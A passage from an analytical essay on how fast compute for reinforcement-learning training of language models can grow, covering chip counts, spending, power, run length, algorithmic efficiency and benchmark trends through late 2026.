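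Other systems achieve similar speedups. *Part II* (2025), on the ROLL Flash system, finds that asynchronous training is up to 2.24 times as fast as synchronous training on reasoning tasks and 2.72 times as fast on tasks with tools. *RollPacker* is 2.03–2.56 times as fast as veRL, a common open-source program, though it is still synchronous. It puts prompts that lead to long rollouts into separate batches, so the long rollouts don't hold up shorter ones. Much of the original loss therefore came from poor scheduling, and developers could recover it without accepting stale rollouts.

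If further engineering raised utilisation from the 7–9% in Hu and colleagues' asynchronous runs to the 23% of DeepSeek's pre-training, the same chips would perform about 2.5 to 3.3 times as many operations. This one-time gain equals eight to ten months of growth at fourfold a year. It would add to growth from spending and better chips, but it would not improve algorithmic efficiency, and longer rollouts would reduce it. For mathematics and short coding tasks, engineers have already removed much of the waiting, but for tasks that take a model hours, the pace of learning depends more on how fast one rollout can run than on how many chips a developer owns.

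## Growth after the catch-up: spending, chips and algorithms

After the catch-up, RL compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute. You's forecast put that growth at fourfold a year. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. A tenfold increase takes 17 months at the fivefold rate and 20 months at the fourfold rate. Both rates describe a period in which companies could keep buying more chips, running them for longer and finding more electricity, all of which may get harder.

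### What fourfold growth consists of

The compute of a training run is a product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × run time × utilisation

Epoch AI estimated how fast the first three grew in the largest runs from 2018 on. The table's last two columns show what would happen to a total growing 4.17-fold a year if one of them stopped growing.

| Part | Growth a year | Share of the growth | Total growth without it | Time for a tenfold increase |
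|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 40% | 2.5× | 31 months |
| Run time | 1.53× | 33% | 2.7× | 28 months |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 27% | 3.0× | 25 months |

Multiplying the three rates gives only about 3.6, because Epoch AI had data on a different set of models for each rate. Among the models with data for all three, the product grew 4.27-fold a year.

Better chips alone would raise training compute 1.41-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would take almost seven years. Most of the growth has come from buying more chips and running them for longer.

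Hardware utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, but Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown because only 22 models had usable figures. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so it can't contribute to growth for long. It can rise further in RL than in pre-training because it starts from a much lower level.

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI clusters and fitted trends to the leading ones from 2019 to 2025. Peak performance at 16-bit precision rose 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each rising about 1.6-fold. The performance of company-owned clusters, measured in the fastest number format their chips support, rose 3.0-fold a year. The length of training runs also grew about 1.4-fold a year, and 3.0 × 1.4 gives 4.2, which matches the trend in training compute.

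Some of that 3.0 came from moving to numbers with fewer bits, which chips can process faster. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 16 and partly to 8, and some already run finished models at 4, so they can't halve the number of bits many more times.

Pilz and colleagues also found that the largest company clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. A company could use this extra capacity for a one-time increase in training compute, but that would leave less for research and customers.

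### Money

The hardware cost of the leading clusters rose 1.9-fold a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Training costs rose faster because runs occupied the hardware for longer and staff costs grew. With a constant budget, a developer would get only the improvement in what a dollar buys, about 1.35-fold a year.

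Compute budgets were still growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its findings up to December, puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If each dollar bought 1.35 times as much compute every year, OpenAI's supply would be growing about fourfold a year. But the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, enough to cancel most of that yearly gain.

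Companies have been able to borrow for this. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports nearly $50 billion of debt financing for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Separate companies, rather than Anthropic, borrowed the money to buy chips and build data centres, and they repay it with income from long leases.

The lenders wanted protection, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on $24 billion of that debt, and 8.5% on a smaller amount that Broadcom didn't cover and that the borrower repays last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for expansions of this size, but much larger ones would need suppliers willing to guarantee much larger debts.

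Compute supply currently looks tighter than capital. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year and still not buy enough compute to meet demand. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Manufacturers achieved this partly because they already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could convert existing factories to AI chips. This advantage is temporary, because further growth will require new factories once most of the suitable capacity makes AI chips.

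### A second catch-up

The leading companies' compute has also been growing faster than the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of that year. They could therefore grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its output, just as RL compute could grow faster than total training compute while its share was small.

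You works through a case in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing fourfold a year while the world's total triples each year. They would use about 80% of the total within five years. In Epoch AI's later list, the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the total grew at that rate instead, the companies would reach 80% in a little over three years, around the beginning of 2029.

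After that, the leading companies could keep growing their compute fourfold a year only if the whole industry's compute grew as fast. You says this would require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, spending would have to triple. From the $1 trillion he suggests for 2027, it would reach about $9 trillion in 2029, which is under a tenth of current world output. He thinks such growth would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

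RL scaling would slow along with everything else, even at a company with plenty of good tasks and an RL method that still produced better results with more compute.

### Electricity and memory

Pilz and colleagues expect electricity to be the main constraint. The power that leading clusters need has doubled every year, and the largest one in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts. On that trend, the largest cluster of 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost about $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They think companies could probably get the chips and the money, but no industrial site has used that much power.

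Electricity supply hasn't yet slowed the growth of the largest sites. The trend implied 600 megawatts for mid-2026, and Epoch AI has since listed an Amazon site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, at about 1,100 megawatts. If power stopped growing, more efficient chips would still multiply a cluster's performance by about 1.34 each year.

OpenAI's plans imply only a mild slowdown. Its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, so capacity grew about threefold a year. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. In You's example of 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year. With chips becoming 1.34 times as efficient each year, OpenAI's compute would then grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of fourfold.

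A shortage of power at any one site should matter less for RL than for pre-training, since the chips that generate rollouts can be far from the ones that update the weights. A shortage of memory chips would matter more, because fast memory limits how quickly a developer can generate long rollouts.

For the same reason, growth in FLOP may understate how quickly RL can expand. Epoch AI's index of inference capacity also accounts for memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Generating rollouts is the same kind of work, so if the comparison holds for RL, rollout production could grow considerably faster than FLOP. However, one year's growth during a change to new kinds of hardware doesn't establish a trend.

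### Runs that newer runs overtake

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute. Run length has a limit regardless of supply, because a developer that starts a very long run commits to the chips and methods available at the start. A competitor that starts later with better ones can finish at the same time with a better model.

In a simple version of the argument, the value of a dollar's worth of chip time rises at a continuous rate g as chips and algorithms improve. A run that has to finish on a fixed date and lasts L years starts with chips and methods that are L years old, so what it achieves is proportional to

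L × e^(−g × L)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI uses yearly improvements of 1.35-fold in hardware per dollar and threefold in algorithms. Then g is ln(1.35) + ln(3), or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI also gets 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. It expects the largest runs to reach that length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

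Faster progress in algorithms shortens the best length for a training run, because long runs go out of date sooner. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the best length would fall to 5.7 months. Shorter runs take away some of the growth in physical compute.

When run time stops growing, a developer can compensate in pre-training by adding chips faster. This only partly works in RL, because with 10-hour rollouts, a fully sequential run of 8.6 months has time for only about 630 updates, however many chips the developer has. But the limit on run time may be looser for RL, since a developer can change the training method or add new tasks partway through and keep the existing weights.

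### How fast algorithms improve

The figures for chips, power and run time exclude gains in algorithmic efficiency. A method that reaches the same score with a third of the compute helps a developer as much as having three times as many chips.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. Epoch AI's calculation of the longest useful training run allows for a gain of twofold to sixfold a year. These estimates come mostly from the years when pre-training drove progress, so they are less reliable for RL than for that earlier period.

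Estimates from December 2025 are higher and even less certain. One is about sixfold a year, with a range from 1, meaning algorithms contribute nothing, to 50, which is far more than chips contribute. Another is 16- to 60-fold a year for catching up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of performance falls after some developer has reached it. Catching up can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can copy methods that already work and train on the leader's outputs, so this estimate is of little use for predicting how much more the leader gets from its own next run.

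Efficiency gains also depend on how much compute a developer has, because some methods help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture-of-experts models. The design might save only 10% of compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but have the same effect as quadrupling compute in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher who measured the gain in the large run would credit the whole factor of four to the algorithm, although most of it appeared only because the developer had paid for more chips.

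Davidson suspects that companies measure efficiency gains by comparing successive models, which can overstate what new methods are worth without extra compute. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵, and that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the 2026 model. The company would report an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of extra compute, it would have to train a model with the new methods at the 2025 scale. If the old methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain would be only 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the real difference is small because companies compare models every few months, before compute has grown much.

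He asked whether AI systems that automate AI research could cause very rapid progress with a fixed stock of chips. The same correction applies, though less strongly, if compute growth only slows. Developers would then miss some of the threefold gain measured in the past, because they wouldn't reach the scales at which the newer methods help.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency. With physical compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year. If growth in physical compute halves to twofold and efficiency growth is unaffected, effective compute still grows sixfold.

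| Case | Physical compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4× | 3× | 12× | 11 months |
| Compute growth halves | 2× | 3× | 6× | 15 months |
| Both slow in proportion | 2× | 1.7× | 3.5× | 22 months |
| Compute stops growing | 1× | 3× | 3× | 25 months |
| Recent compute growth, faster algorithms | 4× | 6× | 24× | 9 months |

In the second row, a tenfold increase takes only four months longer than before. By then, efficiency would supply about 60% of the growth in effective compute, up from 44% in the first row. Efficiency would be the bottleneck in the sense that a company short of chips and power could speed up only by finding better methods.

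But researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and much of the rest went to experiments. If the company's total compute grows more slowly, so will the number or size of its experiments. The third row assumes that efficiency growth slows in the same proportion as compute growth, so its yearly gain falls from a factor of 3 to the square root of 3, about 1.7. A tenfold increase then takes twice as long as it does now.

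Davidson's essay measures how closely the two are linked using r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, which include people as well as compute. In the models he discusses, automated research could keep accelerating without more hardware if r were above 1, but the acceleration would fade if r were below 1. If research inputs had been growing fourfold a year, threefold gains in efficiency would give an r of 0.8 and sixfold gains would give 1.3. The published estimates of efficiency gains would therefore put r on either side of 1, even before any correction for scale.

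The fourth row, in which efficiency keeps improving at its full rate while compute stops growing, seems unlikely unless AI systems take over much of the research and get more out of each experiment. Whether the second or third row is more likely depends on how many useful experiments are small. Small experiments are enough to find methods that work at any scale, but not those that help only in large runs.

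### The record to late 2026

If RL compute caught up when You expected, between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, the pace of model improvement might show it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. A different fit to the index puts the acceleration earlier, in April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

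Growth did not visibly slow after that. The record rose from 136.6 with o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, or 14.8 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 14.9 points a year.

Later scores are harder to add because Epoch AI changed the index's method in November 2026. Globaia, a website that displays Epoch AI's data, shows a record of 174, but it gives GPT-4 a score of 122, where the earlier table had 126. Subtracting a score on the old scale from one on the new scale could make progress appear to speed up when it didn't.

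METR's estimates of how long a task models can complete had also kept rising, but by May 2026 the best models had reached about 16 hours, and METR considered estimates above that unreliable with its current tasks. The estimates therefore wouldn't show a slowdown or an acceleration beyond that point.

### How large a slowdown to expect

When the catch-up ends, progress loses only the extra improvement that came from RL compute growing faster than total training compute. The logarithmic model used earlier for dividing compute between the stages gives a rough estimate of this loss. Each tenfold increase in compute adds p points to the score in pre-training and r points in RL (this r is unrelated to Davidson's), and Ord estimates that p is three times r. During the catch-up, pre-training compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and RL compute by 3. Afterwards, both grow by 0.6. If threefold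 yearly gains in efficiency add 0.48 to each growth rate throughout, the yearly gain in score falls from about 6.7r to 4.3r.

An index rising 14 points a year would then slow to about 9 points a year. If RL compute had been growing tenfold every seven months instead of every four, the index would slow only to about 11.

A change of that size takes time to show. If the catch-up came in April 2026 and cut the pace from 14 points a year to 9, the best model of June would have been less than one point below the trend. If it came in November 2025, the gap by June would have been about three points. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 alone is 159.3 to 165.8, or about three points either way. The straight line up to June 2026 is therefore compatible with a catch-up on You's original schedule, and more so with the later date that follows from DeepSeek's disclosed settings.

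### Which input did the work

Gains from other inputs could also have made up for slower growth in RL. OpenAI's published log-perplexity figures show its pre-trained models improving about seven times faster after February 2026 than before. If they are accurate, pre-training progress sped up at about the time RL would have slowed under You's assumptions. In the AI newsletter *AI #196*, thezvi reports that OpenAI called on other developers to publish the same figures. That would help outsiders distinguish gains in pre-training from later ones, but it wouldn't show how much of the gain in either stage came from more compute and how much from better methods.

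The index follows training compute only loosely, as individual models show. GPT-5 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, although Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points more than DeepSeek-V3, which shares its pre-trained base. That gain equals almost half a year of progress at the frontier, and R1's additional training used a few per cent as many GPU-hours as pre-training. Some of the gain came from letting R1 reason for much longer on each question, so it wasn't all due to training.

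The speed-up in 2024 is also hard to explain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted new results best. But within the same few months, developers increased RL, used more compute on each answer and taught models to write out their reasoning, so trend lines cannot show how much each change contributed.

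The fourth measure, an index based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, didn't speed up. WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't mainly trained for with RL. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where automatic checks make RL easiest to apply. This is consistent with RL having caused much of the acceleration. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of models that predate reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed.

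It also means the index could stay on its trend line while progress elsewhere was slower. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave tasks from its own staff's work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the index. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

You's forecast is about the number of operations used for RL, which a capabilities index doesn't measure. Refuting it would require evidence that RL compute was still growing many times faster than total training compute after the two training stages had reached similar size, but the companies that could provide this evidence don't publish their RL compute.
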